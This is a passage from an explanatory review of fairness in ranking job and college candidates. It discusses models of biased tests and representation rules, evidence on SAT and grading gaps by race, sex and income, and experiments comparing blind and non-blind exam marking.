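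The assumption that groups are equally skilled also needs checking. Emelianov and colleagues treated the results of 384,977 candidates in a 2009 Indian engineering entrance exam as true quality and added artificial noise. Men scored higher on average, 30.8 against 21.2, and their scores varied more. Selecting men and women at equal rates raised the quality of a small selection by up to about 30 per cent when the added noise was much larger for women, but lowered quality by about 2 per cent when the noise was similar for both sexes.

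### Whether to drop a test

If scores are noisy, collecting more information should help, but some people may not be able to supply it. Suppose the scores in the last example summarize everything in an application except a standardized test, which has an error with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. Adding the test improves the estimates more for group B, because the college knew less about its applicants. Group B's share of the top tenth rises from 37 to 44 per cent.

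Now suppose that a third of group B can't take the test and so can't apply, while the number of places stays the same. Group B's share falls to 35 per cent, below the 37 per cent it had without the test. The college still gains from requiring the test, since the average skill of those admitted is 1.46 rather than 1.42. Group B's share is the same with or without the test when about 26 per cent of the group lacks access.

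Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. They cite a finding that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would also do so if they took an exam, but take neither. In their simulations with records from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improves every measure in some cases and worsens every measure in others. An employer deciding whether to drop a skills test would need to know how much information the test adds to the rest of the application for each group, and how many good applicants it deters.

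### Reserving a place among the finalists

Equal selection rates are one kind of representation constraint, a rule that guarantees a group some share of the places. The Rooney Rule, adopted by the US National Football League in 2002, is a weaker kind. It requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a reserved place would raise the quality of the finalists. Critics worry that such rules force employers to consider weaker candidates.

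"Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias" models a committee that chooses *k* finalists. For every majority applicant there are α minority applicants, where α is at most 1. Each applicant has a potential, such as the number of citations a scientist will collect over a career. The chance that an applicant's potential exceeds *t* is *t*^−(1+δ), a power law under which a few applicants far outperform everyone else. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides every minority applicant's potential by a bias factor, β.

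The rule matters only when the committee would have chosen *k* majority finalists. The best minority applicant then replaces the weakest of them. Call the potential of this minority applicant X and that of the displaced finalist Y. The rule raises expected quality exactly when

E[X − Y | X < βY] > 0

In words, X must exceed Y on average across the cases where the committee's biased comparison put X lower.

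The condition is simplest when there are two finalists and the bias is infinite, so that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. The second-best majority applicant has, on average, δ/(1+δ) times the potential of the best. The best minority applicant has α^(1/(1+δ)) times that potential. The reserved place therefore raises quality if

α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

With δ = 1, the right-hand side is a quarter. If there are more than a quarter as many minority applicants as majority applicants, the best minority applicant beats the second-best majority applicant on average.

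With a finite bias, the condition is harder to meet. Setting δ = 1 in Kleinberg and Raghavan's full formula shows that when the groups are equally large, the rule helps only if the committee undervalues minority applicants by a factor of more than about 1.85. If there are half as many minority applicants as majority applicants, the factor must exceed about 2.9. If there are fewer than a quarter as many, the rule does not help at any level of bias.

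The rule can also raise the average quality of shortlists while making most of them worse. With infinite bias, δ = 1 and α = 0.3, the newcomer is stronger than the displaced finalist only about 41 per cent of the time, but is occasionally so much stronger that these gains outweigh the more frequent losses.

The results depend heavily on how talent is distributed. If potential has an upper limit and the groups are equally large, reserving one of two finalist places always helps when there are enough applicants. In the earlier calculation, which used bell curves and a fixed shift, stricter selection widened the gap. If talent instead follows a power law and the bias is multiplicative, the minority's selection rate is lower by the same factor, β^(1+δ), at every strict cutoff.

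### If the groups are not equally able

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that potential has the same distribution in both groups. They argue that in many settings the real differences seem small compared with the effects of bias, and that equal groups are the natural case to understand first. If the assumption is wrong, the conclusion can reverse. For example, if minority applicants' true potential is lower by the factor β, the committee's ranking is correct and every swap the rule forces makes the finalists weaker.

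Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the bias factor β from a firm's hiring record, but only by assuming that the groups are equally able. Suppose a firm gets equally many applicants from each group and hires a minority applicant one year in five. The estimate of β is 2 if δ is 1, and 1.41 if δ is 3. An unbiased firm whose minority applicants were weaker could have the same record. Telling these cases apart would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the hiring committee's judgment.

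*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models a college that admits students from two groups using the same cutoff on a noisy exam, and an employer that hires from among the graduates. If one group has lower average skill, a rational employer will demand higher grades from its graduates, because a larger share of them will have passed the exam by luck. If the exam had been biased against that group, though, its graduates would probably be more skilled than their scores suggest, because they passed despite the bias.

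### From a fairer shortlist to fairer hiring

US employment law prohibits hiring quotas, so companies usually apply representation rules to the shortlist. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) ask whether a balanced shortlist leads to balanced hiring when the manager who makes the final choice is unbiased. In their model, women are a minority of applicants but equally able. An algorithm shortlists equal numbers of women and men, so it has to go further down the list of women than the list of men.

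If the manager judges candidates on criteria unrelated to the algorithm's, the women's lower screening scores don't matter and half of the hires are women. If the manager's scores match the algorithm's perfectly, the manager rejects the extra women on the shortlist and the rule changes nothing. Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated the rule on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms and found that its effect varied widely between types of job, mostly because of the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's. They got better results by shortlisting women and men whom managers were likely to overlook but who were still competitive by the managers' standards. The hiring outcomes were simulated, so they don't show how real managers would respond to such a list.

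Agreement between evaluators can also help a disadvantaged group. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, consider two employers, with every applicant preferring the same one. Suppose each hires a tenth of all applicants, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both employers multiply group B's scores by 0.9. Group B gets about 39 per cent of the jobs if the employers rank on the same quality, but about 29 per cent if they rank on unrelated qualities. The difference arises because the bias reduces group B's share more near the top of a list. Employers ranking on the same quality together take the top fifth of one list, while those ranking on unrelated qualities each take roughly the top tenth of their own.

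A representation rule may not be the best remedy even when bias is certain. In *Bias in Evaluation Processes*, Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared two such rules with two ways of improving the evaluation itself, such as training the evaluators or using structured interviews. Each of the four remedies did best in some of the paper's simulations.

### Learning from people whom biased managers hired

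So far, the ranker has used scores directly. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a learned ranker can reverse the prejudice in the decisions behind its training data, though many people expect it to copy that prejudice.

Suppose a manager considers applicants from groups W and B who have identical records. If hired, their performance would vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager can judge it from interviews whose results are not recorded. The manager hires anyone from group W whose performance would be above 0 but, out of prejudice, requires at least 0.5 from group B. A program then learns to predict performance from the records and group membership of the people hired.

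The hired members of group W perform at 0.80 on average, and those of group B at 1.14, because group B members had to be better to be hired. The program therefore predicts higher performance for someone from group B than for someone from group W with the same record, and ranks group B higher. More prejudice would have raised group B's predicted performance further. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The true average is 0, so the predictions are too high for both groups, and more so for group B.

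The result depends on the label and on whose records the program learns from. The table shows three choices for the same manager and the same applicants.

| What the program learns to predict | Group W | Group B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, using only people who were hired | 0.80 | 1.14 | Group B |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 50% | 31% | Group W |
| Performance, counting rejected applicants as 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Group W |

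The manager's prejudice affects only who is in the data in the first row, but in the second and third rows it affects the label, and the program learns it. Rambachan and Roth note that firms commonly train hiring software on past hiring decisions, as in the second row.

Reversal also requires an unbiased label. If supervisors rate group B's work 0.34 too low, group B's advantage in the first row disappears, and if they underrate it by more, group W has the advantage. The manager must also have had useful information that the data don't contain. Otherwise, the manager could not tell which applicants with the same record would perform better, and a higher bar would not select better ones. Removing group membership from the features makes the direction of the effect unpredictable unless other features reveal the group.

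The form of the prejudice also matters. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which two departments each interview one minority and one majority candidate a year, with abilities drawn at random from 1, 5, 9 and 13. One department hires the minority candidate only if they are more than twice as good as the majority candidate, and its minority hires average 10. The other requires them to be more than three times as good, and its minority hires average 9. The stricter department's average is lower because it rejects a minority candidate with ability 13 when the majority candidate has ability 5. A program trained on the hires' performance would learn to rate minority candidates lower at the more prejudiced department.

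Rambachan and Roth tested their result on records of police searches in New York, using simulated levels of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a program trained on what the searches found rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while programs trained on the other two labels rated more of them as high-risk. This confirms that the mechanism works with real records, though only simulated bias was tested. To know whether a particular hiring system reverses or inherits bias, an investigator needs the label it was trained on, the rule for selecting its training data, and some evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed.

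### When people expect unfair treatment

All the models above take skill as given. But people who expect rejection may train less, so an unfair ranking can change the skills that the next ranking measures.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models two groups of workers that start out identical. Workers first decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. An employer then sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and decides whom to put in the better job. If the employer believes that few members of a group are qualified, it requires stronger test results from them. This can make the investment less worthwhile for that group, so fewer of its members become qualified and the employer's belief turns out to be correct.

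A simple example shows how this can happen. Workers take a test whose result can be a pass, a fail or unclear. Qualified workers pass a quarter of the time, unqualified workers fail three-quarters of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of training varies evenly across workers from 0 to 100. An employer gains 2 from putting a qualified worker in that job and loses 3 from putting an unqualified one there, so it wants to be at least 60 per cent sure that a worker is qualified.

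Suppose the employer accepts workers from group W whose test results are unclear. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 25 to 100 per cent, so it is worth 75, and three-quarters of the group train. A worker with an unclear result then has a 90 per cent chance of being qualified, so the employer is right to accept them. Now suppose the employer rejects workers from group B whose results are unclear. Training raises their chance of getting the job only from 0 to 25 per cent, so a quarter of the group train. A worker with an unclear result then has a 50 per cent chance of being qualified, and the employer is right to reject them. The test works identically for both groups, and the employer's beliefs about both are accurate.

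According to Coate and Loury, a rule requiring equal promotion rates may break this pattern. If employers start accepting unclear results from group B, three-quarters of the group will train and the difference between the groups will vanish. But employers may instead end up patronizing the disadvantaged group, as Coate and Loury put it. Suppose group W makes up four-fifths of the workforce and employers still think that only a quarter of group B is qualified. To promote both groups at the same rate of 81 per cent, they accept every group B worker who passes or gets an unclear result, along with two-thirds of those who fail. Training then raises a group B worker's chance of promotion only from 75 to 100 per cent. Because training is worth only 25 to these workers, a quarter of them train, which is the share employers already believed to be qualified.

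The theory allows both outcomes, so a government can't use it alone to predict which one will occur. The outcome depends on how much training costs, how informative the test is and how workers expect employers to treat them. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for getting better jobs would remove stereotypes more reliably than making employers promote them.

*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models hiring by an employer who has no stereotypes and uses a ranking that ignores group membership. The groups of applicants differ only in what they think the job is worth, perhaps because one expects lower pay after being hired. Each applicant weighs that value against the effort of competing. With very many applicants and no differences in initial ability, each applicant makes either just enough effort to be selected or none.

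Suppose group W's valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and group B's from 0 to 0.9. The groups are the same size, and the employer selects a tenth of all applicants. It then selects about 14.7 per cent of group W and 5.3 per cent of group B. An expected reward that is 10 per cent lower therefore cuts group B's selection rate to 36 per cent of group W's. If group B expected 20 per cent less, none of its members would compete.

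These large effects depend heavily on the assumption that valuations have an upper limit. If valuations instead follow a power law with δ = 1, the same 10 per cent difference leaves group B's selection rate at 81 per cent of group W's. Applying the model to real applicants would therefore require data on how much they value the job, especially among those who value it most.

The preferred employer has the same selection rates, 14.7 and 5.3 per cent, in the example based on Kumar and Vishnoi's model, where the evaluators marked group B's scores down by 10 per cent. In that example, dividing group B's scores by 0.9 would make the selection rates equal again. In the effort model, the scores are accurate and the unsuccessful applicants from group B have not prepared, so raising their scores would not make them readier for the job. The employer would instead have to change what group B expects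 to gain from the job, for example by closing a pay gap.

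## Population data and natural experiments on gaps in grades and test scores

The models in the last section assumed a gap. Real gaps are easiest to see on the SAT, which about two million American school leavers take each year. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) names McKinsey, Bain, Goldman Sachs and Amazon among the employers that have also used SAT scores to screen job applicants, even those with advanced degrees.

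### Gaps on the SAT

The table compares the 2015 maths averages that Zehlike and colleagues quote with figures for the class of 2025 from the *2025 Total Group SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) by College Board, which runs the test. The maths section and the reading and writing section are each scored out of 800, so the highest total is 1600. The last three columns give the share of each group at or above a given total. These shares are sums of rounded figures, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

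| Group | Maths, 2015 | Maths, 2025 | Total, 2025 | 1000 or more | 1200 or more | 1400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 598 | 630 | 1229 | 84% | 59% | 26% |
| White | 534 | 527 | 1077 | 65% | 30% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 457 | 454 | 928 | 35% | 11% | 2% |
| Black | 428 | 440 | 904 | 29% | 8% | 1% |

College Board changed the test and its scale after 2015, so the two maths columns show only that the groups stayed in the same order. On the newer scale, the gap between white and Black averages was 181 points in College Board's *2019 SAT Suite Annual Report* (2019) and 173 points in 2025. College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026) reports that the overall average for the class of 2026 rose 16 points to 1045, with gains in every demographic group.

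The 173-point gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, larger than the half a standard deviation assumed in the earlier example of a biased test. As in that example, the imbalance grows as the cutoff rises. White test-takers are a little over twice as likely as Black test-takers to reach 1000, nearly four times as likely to reach 1200 and several times as likely to reach 1400.

These averages also depend on who takes the test. Some states give it to every pupil during the school day, while elsewhere mostly college applicants sign up for it. Pupils who took it only on a school day averaged 906, and those who took it only on a weekend averaged 1173.

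The gap between the sexes is much smaller. Men averaged 1035 in 2025 and women 1021. Women were two points ahead in reading and writing and 15 points behind in maths. But men's scores were more spread out in maths, so 12 per cent of men scored 700 or more, compared with 7 per cent of women. Voyer and Voyer (2014), in *Gender Differences in Scholastic Achievement*, pooled hundreds of comparisons and found that girls get somewhat better school grades than boys, with the smallest difference in maths. Shifting weight from test scores to grades, as in Asudeh and colleagues' example, will therefore tend to help women.

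Gaps by family background are wider than the 173-point gap between white and Black averages. Test-takers whose parents had not finished high school averaged 874, and those with a parent who had a graduate degree averaged 1177. The College Board doesn't know what parents earn, so it uses the median family income in each test-taker's neighbourhood. Test-takers from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods averaged 897, and those from the richest fifth averaged 1161.

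Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, has better data on income because it linked test scores to parents' tax records. In 2023, its researchers Chetty, Deming and Friedman reported that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were 13 times as likely as children from low-income families to score at least 1300 on the SAT or the equivalent on the ACT, a rival test. Part of this difference arises because only about one in five of the poorest children took either test.

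### Segregated cities

Black pupils in segregated areas score lower than Black pupils elsewhere. This may be because segregation lowers scores, or because families with more money or more interest in schooling moved to integrated areas. Card and Rothstein (2006), in *Racial Segregation and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, dealt with the second possibility by comparing whole metropolitan areas, since a family's choice of neighbourhood within a metropolitan area cannot affect that area's average.

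They used SAT records from about a third of test-takers in the classes of 1998 to 2001, in 189 metropolitan areas. For each city they calculated the gap between Black and white scores, which cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as the general quality of the city's schools. They then measured segregation as a difference in exposure. If the average Black pupil's schoolmates are 60 per cent Black or Hispanic and the average white pupil's are 20 per cent, school segregation is 0.4. Complete segregation would be 1 and complete integration 0. They did the same for neighbours and estimated

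score gap = γ × school segregation + δ × neighbourhood segregation + controls

where γ and δ are the effects of the two kinds of segregation.

In a model with few controls and school segregation as the only measure of segregation, moving from complete segregation to complete integration was associated with a 125-point rise in Black pupils' scores relative to white pupils', about 60 per cent of the overall gap. When Card and Rothstein controlled for parents' education and income, single parenthood, child poverty and features of the city, the estimate fell to about 45 points, a quarter of the gap. If every Black test-taker in 2025 had scored 45 points higher, the share of Black test-takers with 1200 or more would have risen from 8 to about 11 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of white test-takers. This calculation is only a rough guide because the 45-point estimate comes from an older version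 of the test.

The main threat to the result is that families also choose between cities. If ambitious Black families moved to integrated cities, their children would score higher there even if segregation had no effect. Card and Rothstein found no sign of such migration after controlling for city characteristics. Their estimate also did not change when they controlled for the unexplained wage gap between Black and white parents, a proxy for family differences missing from their data. They think their estimate is too low because weaker students in segregated cities are less likely to take the SAT.

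Experiments and court orders provide a separate check and tend to show smaller effects. Card and Rothstein describe a study of desegregation orders in the 1970s and 1980s, which narrowed the gap between Black and white pupils in their share of Black schoolmates by about 20 percentage points. Black dropout rates fell by 3 points relative to white rates. In Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that helped families leave public housing for less poor areas, children's test scores did not change significantly. However, the share of minority residents was only about 7 percentage points lower in the families' new neighbourhoods, so the experiment provides little evidence about segregation. Vigdor and Ludwig's literature review, *Segregation and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, concludes that several studies support a causal effect of segregation, though many of them find a small one.

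### Segregated schools and poor schools

When Card and Rothstein included both neighbourhood and school segregation in their analysis, neighbourhood segregation had a clear effect on the test score gap and school segregation had almost none, though the data were also consistent with equal effects. One possible reason for the weak school effect is that Black and white pupils in an integrated school may still sit in separate classes. White pupils were more likely to take honours courses in cities with more integrated schools, but Black pupils were not.

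Reardon, Weathers and colleagues (2022) reach a different conclusion about schools in *Is Separate Still Unequal?*, finding that gaps in test scores grew faster where schools were more segregated. They used test results from 2008–09 to 2018–19 for more than 50 million pupils in over 10,000 school districts. Much of the gap is already present when children start school, and schools can't have caused that part, so the researchers measured how fast gaps grew between the third and eighth grades (roughly ages 8 to 14). They also allowed for segregation between neighbourhoods.

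They then separated a school's racial make-up from its poverty. A district could have Black and white pupils in entirely different schools, yet the same share of poor pupils in every school. The faster growth of gaps disappeared after the researchers accounted for differences in school poverty. Differences in measured teacher characteristics, such as experience, explained about a fifth of the effect between Black and white pupils. The study is observational, so something else about districts with unequal school poverty could be responsible, but its focus on growth rules out any cause that stopped acting before third grade.

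The two studies differ on whether the harm comes through schools or neighbourhoods, but both suggest that poverty is an important channel. In Card and Rothstein's data, differences in neighbours' income accounted for up to half of the effect of neighbourhood segregation.

Rankings earlier in life also help to segregate schools. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) cites an estimate that admission criteria account for roughly half of the racial segregation among New York City's public middle schools. A child rejected by a middle school at 11 may learn less at another school, and so score lower when an employer or university ranks applicants years later. Districts could reduce segregation without changing admissions by merging the catchment areas of neighbouring schools. *Merging public elementary schools to reduce racial/ethnic segregation* (2025) simulated mergers of two or three such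 areas in 200 large districts. In the simulation, segregation fell by a fifth in the median district, and the average drive to school grew by a few minutes. The paper did not estimate the effect on scores.

### School budgets and hot classrooms

Changes in school funding come closer to an experiment, because courts and legislatures changed the rules in different years in different states. In *School Finance Reform and the Distribution of Student Achievement*, Lafortune, Rothstein and Schanzenbach (2018) studied American reforms after 1990 that gave more money to low-income districts. They compared each state before and after its reform with states that had not reformed at the time, using a national test given to a sample of pupils. Spending in low-income districts rose quickly after a reform, while test scores rose gradually. After ten years, pupils in the poorest districts had gained about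 a tenth of a standard deviation relative to those in the richest, which closed about a fifth of the gap in scores.

The gradual rise is what we would expect if money improves learning, since pupils who had nearly finished school at the time of the reform had little time to benefit. But the reforms did not noticeably narrow the statewide gap between Black and white pupils. Many Black pupils live in districts with average incomes, which received little of the extra money.

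Heat varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to pupils. *Heat and Learning* (Park, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) used records of 10 million pupils who took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, more than once. It compared each pupil's scores after hotter and cooler school years, so differences in family or ability between pupils can't explain the result. In schools without air conditioning, a school year 1°F hotter reduced that year's learning by about 1 per cent. Hot weekends and summers had little effect, which suggests the harm happened in class. Black and Hispanic pupils were more likely to live in hot places and attend schools without air conditioning, and the researchers attribute about 5 per cent of the racial gap in scores to heat.

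These studies show that better conditions raise scores, but they don't show that the lower scores were wrong. If a pupil learns less algebra in a hot classroom and then does badly in an algebra test, the score may accurately reflect what the pupil knows. Ben, the applicant, was eight points behind in skill because of his school, and his test score understated that skill by another four. Moving children like Ben to Walt's school could show how far their scores would rise, but not whether Ben's score of 58 understated what he could do at 18.

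Conditions that affect pupils only on exam day, by contrast, can change their scores without changing what they know. Ebenstein, Lavy and Roth (2016), in *The Long-Run Economic Consequences of High-Stakes Examinations*, studied pupils in Israel who sat several school-leaving exams between 2000 and 2002. The same pupil scored lower on days with more fine-particle pollution. By 2010, pupils who had been exposed to more pollution during their exams had less higher education and lower earnings. The scores had misstated their skill, and the error affected their later education and pay. Such errors would act like the random noise in the earlier models unless one group regularly sat exams in more polluted air.

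### Discrimination and poverty

Some of these conditions would lower any poor child's scores. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Racial Income Gap Narrows But Remains Huge* (2026) reports that the median income of Black households is 62 per cent of the median for non-Hispanic white households. With a difference that large, poverty alone would produce a racial gap in scores, even if schools treated poor children of every race alike.

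Researchers often try to separate the effects of poverty and discrimination by comparing children from similar families. In *How Parental Engagement, Race, and Socioeconomic Factors Impact Children's School Readiness* (2026), The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education describes a study in which Black and white children had comparable reading scores after researchers adjusted for their parents' income, education and engagement, but a gap in maths remained. This adjustment may remove some of the effect of discrimination, because parents may earn less as a result of discrimination by employers or their own segregated schooling. The remaining gap in maths could come from unmeasured family differences rather than discrimination.

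Parents' education itself has some effect on children's test scores. *Parental environment and student achievement* (2025) used an instrumental variable, an outside influence on parents' education that should affect children's scores only through that education. More parental education raised children's scores in third and sixth grade, but by tenth grade the effect was statistically significant only in English. If that pattern held elsewhere, a test at 16 would reflect parents' education less than a test at 8 does, at least in maths.

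Black and Hispanic households live in poorer neighbourhoods than white households with the same income, according to research cited by Reardon and colleagues. Their finding that school poverty explains the growth of gaps therefore shows how the harm reaches pupils, but not why Black pupils attend poorer schools. Past housing discrimination, present discrimination, a lack of inherited wealth and a preference for living near relatives could all contribute.

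The evidence for historical discrimination is stronger because the law separated pupils by race. Before 1954, Southern states ran separate school systems, which let white voters direct money away from Black schools. Substantial desegregation of the South began only in the late 1960s. The share of Black pupils in the United States who attended schools where at least 90 per cent of pupils belonged to minorities fell from 64 per cent in 1968 to 33 per cent by the early 1980s. Reardon and colleagues cite several studies in which Southern desegregation improved Black pupils' educational outcomes without harming white pupils. Because officials had assigned those pupils to schools by race, poverty alone can't explain their earlier disadvantage.

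The heat and funding studies are less closely linked to discrimination. Heat in an old school without air conditioning harms everyone inside, and a finance reform helps a poor white district in the same way as a poor Black one. Anyone who objects to all unequal opportunity can treat these effects alike, whatever their cause. Under Hellman's principle, though, an employer has a special reason to avoid adding to the harm only if an injustice caused it, and the employer can't tell that from a test score.

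### The same test score and different wages

If employers pay for skills, people who start work with more skills should later earn more. Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, tested this with a survey that had followed young Americans since 1979. In 1980, the participants took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a reading and maths test that the US military uses to select recruits. Neal and Johnson kept only those who were 18 or younger at the time, so that few had held a full-time job that could have affected their scores. They then looked at their wages in 1990 and 1991.

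Black men earned about 22 per cent less than white men of the same age. Among men with the same test score, the gap was about 7 per cent. For women, the test score accounted for the entire gap.

One reading is that employers discriminated much less than the raw gap suggests. If they had paid Black men less for the same skills, most of the gap would have remained among men with equal scores. Neal and Johnson concluded that policy should focus on the obstacles Black children face in gaining skills, though they accepted that the remaining 7 per cent gap was some evidence of employer discrimination.

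On another reading, the test scores already reflected discrimination. Neal and Johnson themselves traced part of the gap in scores to pupils' families and schools. Employers could have paid everyone strictly by skill and still passed on the effects of segregated schooling. Bohren and colleagues would call this technological systemic discrimination. This reading concerns how people came to have different skills, so it is compatible with the first, which concerns what employers did.

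Black teenagers' test scores could also have been lower because they expected unfair treatment. In Coate and Loury's model, workers train less if training is unlikely to get them a better job. Neal and Johnson looked for a sign of this and found that a higher test score raised Black men's wages at least as much as white men's. This is evidence against the idea that skills raised Black men's wages less, but Black teenagers in 1980 could still have expected a smaller benefit.

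Lang and Manove (2011), in *Education and Labor Market Discrimination*, found that Black men stay in education longer than white men with the same test score. Suppose a Black man and a white man have equal scores and equal pay, but the Black man has two more years of college. Neal and Johnson's comparison would show no gap, even though he earns nothing extra for those years. When Lang and Manove compared men with the same score and the same education, a substantial wage gap reappeared.

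Neal and Johnson had left education out on purpose, because people choose how long to study partly based on the jobs they expect. Which comparison is better depends on why Black men studied longer. Lang and Manove suggest that employers find it harder to judge Black applicants' skills directly, so Black men gain more from a qualification that proves their skills. If so, comparing men by test score alone leaves out the extra time Black men must spend in education to earn the same wage, because of discrimination or poor information.

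Wage comparisons also miss people without jobs. If Black men with low earning power are more often out of work, the comparison leaves out many of them and the wage gap looks too small. *Racial Disparity in Unemployment* (Ritter and Taylor, 2011) used the same kind of data and found that early test scores account for most of the wage gap but leave a large part of the unemployment gap unexplained. This matters for candidate ranking because hiring determines who earns a wage at all. Unequal treatment by employers could explain the unexplained part, but so could unequal access to nearby jobs or to friends who hear of vacancies.

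## Experiments on graders, referees and hiring managers

Population data show that groups end up with different grades and work histories. Grades depend partly on teachers' judgments, and managers decide who gets a first job. Researchers can test whether a candidate's group affects these decisions by hiding it from some of the evaluators, or by changing the name on otherwise identical work.

### The same exam with and without a name

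Suppose examiners who see only a number on each paper give boys an average of 70 and girls 74. The pupils' own teachers then mark an equivalent exam and give boys 73 and girls 80. The teachers were more generous to everyone, but they added 3 points for boys and 6 for girls:

marking bias = (73 − 70) − (80 − 74) = −3

The comparison is between each group's non-blind marks and its own blind marks, so real differences in knowledge cancel out. General leniency also cancels out because it raises both groups' non-blind marks. The remaining difference is a 3-point penalty for boys. But unfair questions and bad teaching cancel out too, because they affect both blind and non-blind marks. The comparison would therefore have missed all of Ben's 12-point gap, which came from his school and the test's questions.

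Israel's school-leaving exams come close to this design. Pupils sit a school exam that their own teacher marks. One to three weeks later they sit a state exam in the same format, with questions from the same bank. Two outside examiners mark it without seeing the pupils' names. In *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, Lavy (2008) compared the two marks in nine subjects at secular Jewish schools, with about 55,000 pairs of marks in maths alone.

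Boys did worse relative to girls in all nine subjects when the marker knew who they were, the opposite of what Lavy had expected. The penalty ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in literature to 0.18 in English, though the chemistry estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance. In English, boys scored 0.11 standard deviations above girls on the blind exam but about 0.07 below them on the exam marked by their teachers. The final mark averages the two exams, so roughly half of the penalty stays on the record universities use to choose students.

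The state exam wasn't perfectly blind, because examiners could sometimes guess a pupil's sex from handwriting or Hebrew verb forms, but the penalty was about as large in subjects where pupils mostly wrote numbers or ticked boxes. A more serious problem is that teachers may have marked boys down for bad behaviour. Lavy had no records of behaviour, so he used teachers' maths marks from the year before as a stand-in, and the penalty shrank only from 0.12 to 0.10. The penalty also varied with the teacher's sex, age and experience, which Lavy takes as evidence that the cause lay with the teachers. But it could also vary this way if teachers differ in how harshly they punish the same behaviour.

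*Assessing knowledge or classroom behavior?* (2022) used data on pupils' behaviour in Brazil. Teachers there raised the marks of well-behaved pupils and lowered those of badly behaved ones, which explained a large part of the penalty for boys. Such marks are still wrong as a measure of knowledge, but an employer who cares about conduct at work might find them useful.

### Penalties in both directions

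Researchers can keep children's behaviour from affecting their grades by giving teachers the work of children they have never met. Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, held an exam competition in India for 69 children aged 7 to 14, with a prize worth more than half their parents' monthly earnings. They removed the children's details, put a randomly chosen age, sex and caste on each cover sheet, and had local teachers mark copies of the exams. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, reports a sample of 120 teachers in its summary, *Discrimination in Grading in India*.

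Teachers marked the same exam 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower (at most 1.5 percentage points) when the cover sheet listed the child as lower-caste. The child's sex and age made no difference on average. The penalty came from lower-caste teachers, while higher-caste teachers didn't appear to discriminate. It was also larger for exams near the start of the pile. This suggests that teachers relied on caste while they were still unsure what a good answer looked like, since simple dislike of lower-caste children would not have faded as they graded.

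In a later Indian experiment, Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani found a much larger penalty of 0.29 standard deviations for a lower-caste surname. The penalty disappeared among teachers who had done an exercise designed to evoke empathy.

Studies of race and immigration also disagree. Botelho, Madeira and Rangel (2015) found in *Racial Discrimination in Grading* that Brazilian teachers gave Black eighth-graders lower maths grades than white classmates who behaved similarly and did equally well on blindly marked tests. An earlier version, *Discrimination Goes to School* (2014), also found that Black pupils were less likely than equally proficient white pupils to move up to high school. Sahlström and Silliman (2024) found a small penalty for immigrants in Finland, nearly all of it among high-performing pupils. But in Germany, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) found in *Discrimination in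 Grading?* that ethnic minority pupils were further behind on anonymous tests than in their teachers' ratings.

| Study | Country | Effect when the marker knows the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lavy | Israel | 0.05 to 0.18 SD against boys |
| Hanna and Linden | India | 0.03 to 0.08 SD against lower castes |
| Ramachandran and colleagues | India | 0.29 SD against lower castes |
| Botelho and colleagues | Brazil | Against Black pupils |
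| Sahlström and Silliman | Finland | 0.06 SD against immigrants |
| Bredtmann and colleagues | Germany | In favour of ethnic minorities |

An employer therefore can't assume that teachers' marks understate the ability of whichever group is worse off. Most of these penalties are also small compared with the gap between Black and white SAT scores, which is three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the earlier model of a biased test, an employer takes the top tenth of candidates from two equally skilled groups. With a penalty of 0.06 standard deviations, the employer would select 9.5 per cent of the penalised group and 10.5 per cent of the other. With a penalty of 0.29, the shares would be 7.5 and 12.5 per cent.

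Using a grade average could increase the effect of biased grading. Averaging many marks removes much of the random error but not a penalty that every teacher applies. Because averages are spread more narrowly than single marks, the same penalty is larger relative to that spread.

The evidence is mixed on whether clearer marking criteria reduce the grading penalty. In Finland, the penalty was largest in subjects where teachers had more discretion. In India, it was no larger in art than in maths, partly because teachers gave partial credit generously in maths, which made the marking more subjective.

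Biased marks can also change what pupils later learn. Lavy and Sand (2018), in *On the Origins of Gender Gaps in Human Capital*, studied primary schools in Tel Aviv that had assigned teachers and pupils to classes at random. They measured each teacher's bias by comparing school exams with blindly marked national ones, then followed the pupils through high school. In their 2014 draft, they report that teachers who favoured boys raised boys' later achievement and lowered girls'. An accurate test taken after that would show a real difference in skill, which the teachers' bias had helped to create. In Finland, immigrants at schools with biased teachers were less likely to continue to higher education, even though universities there didn't use the teachers' marks.

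### How a rejection becomes a gap on the résumé

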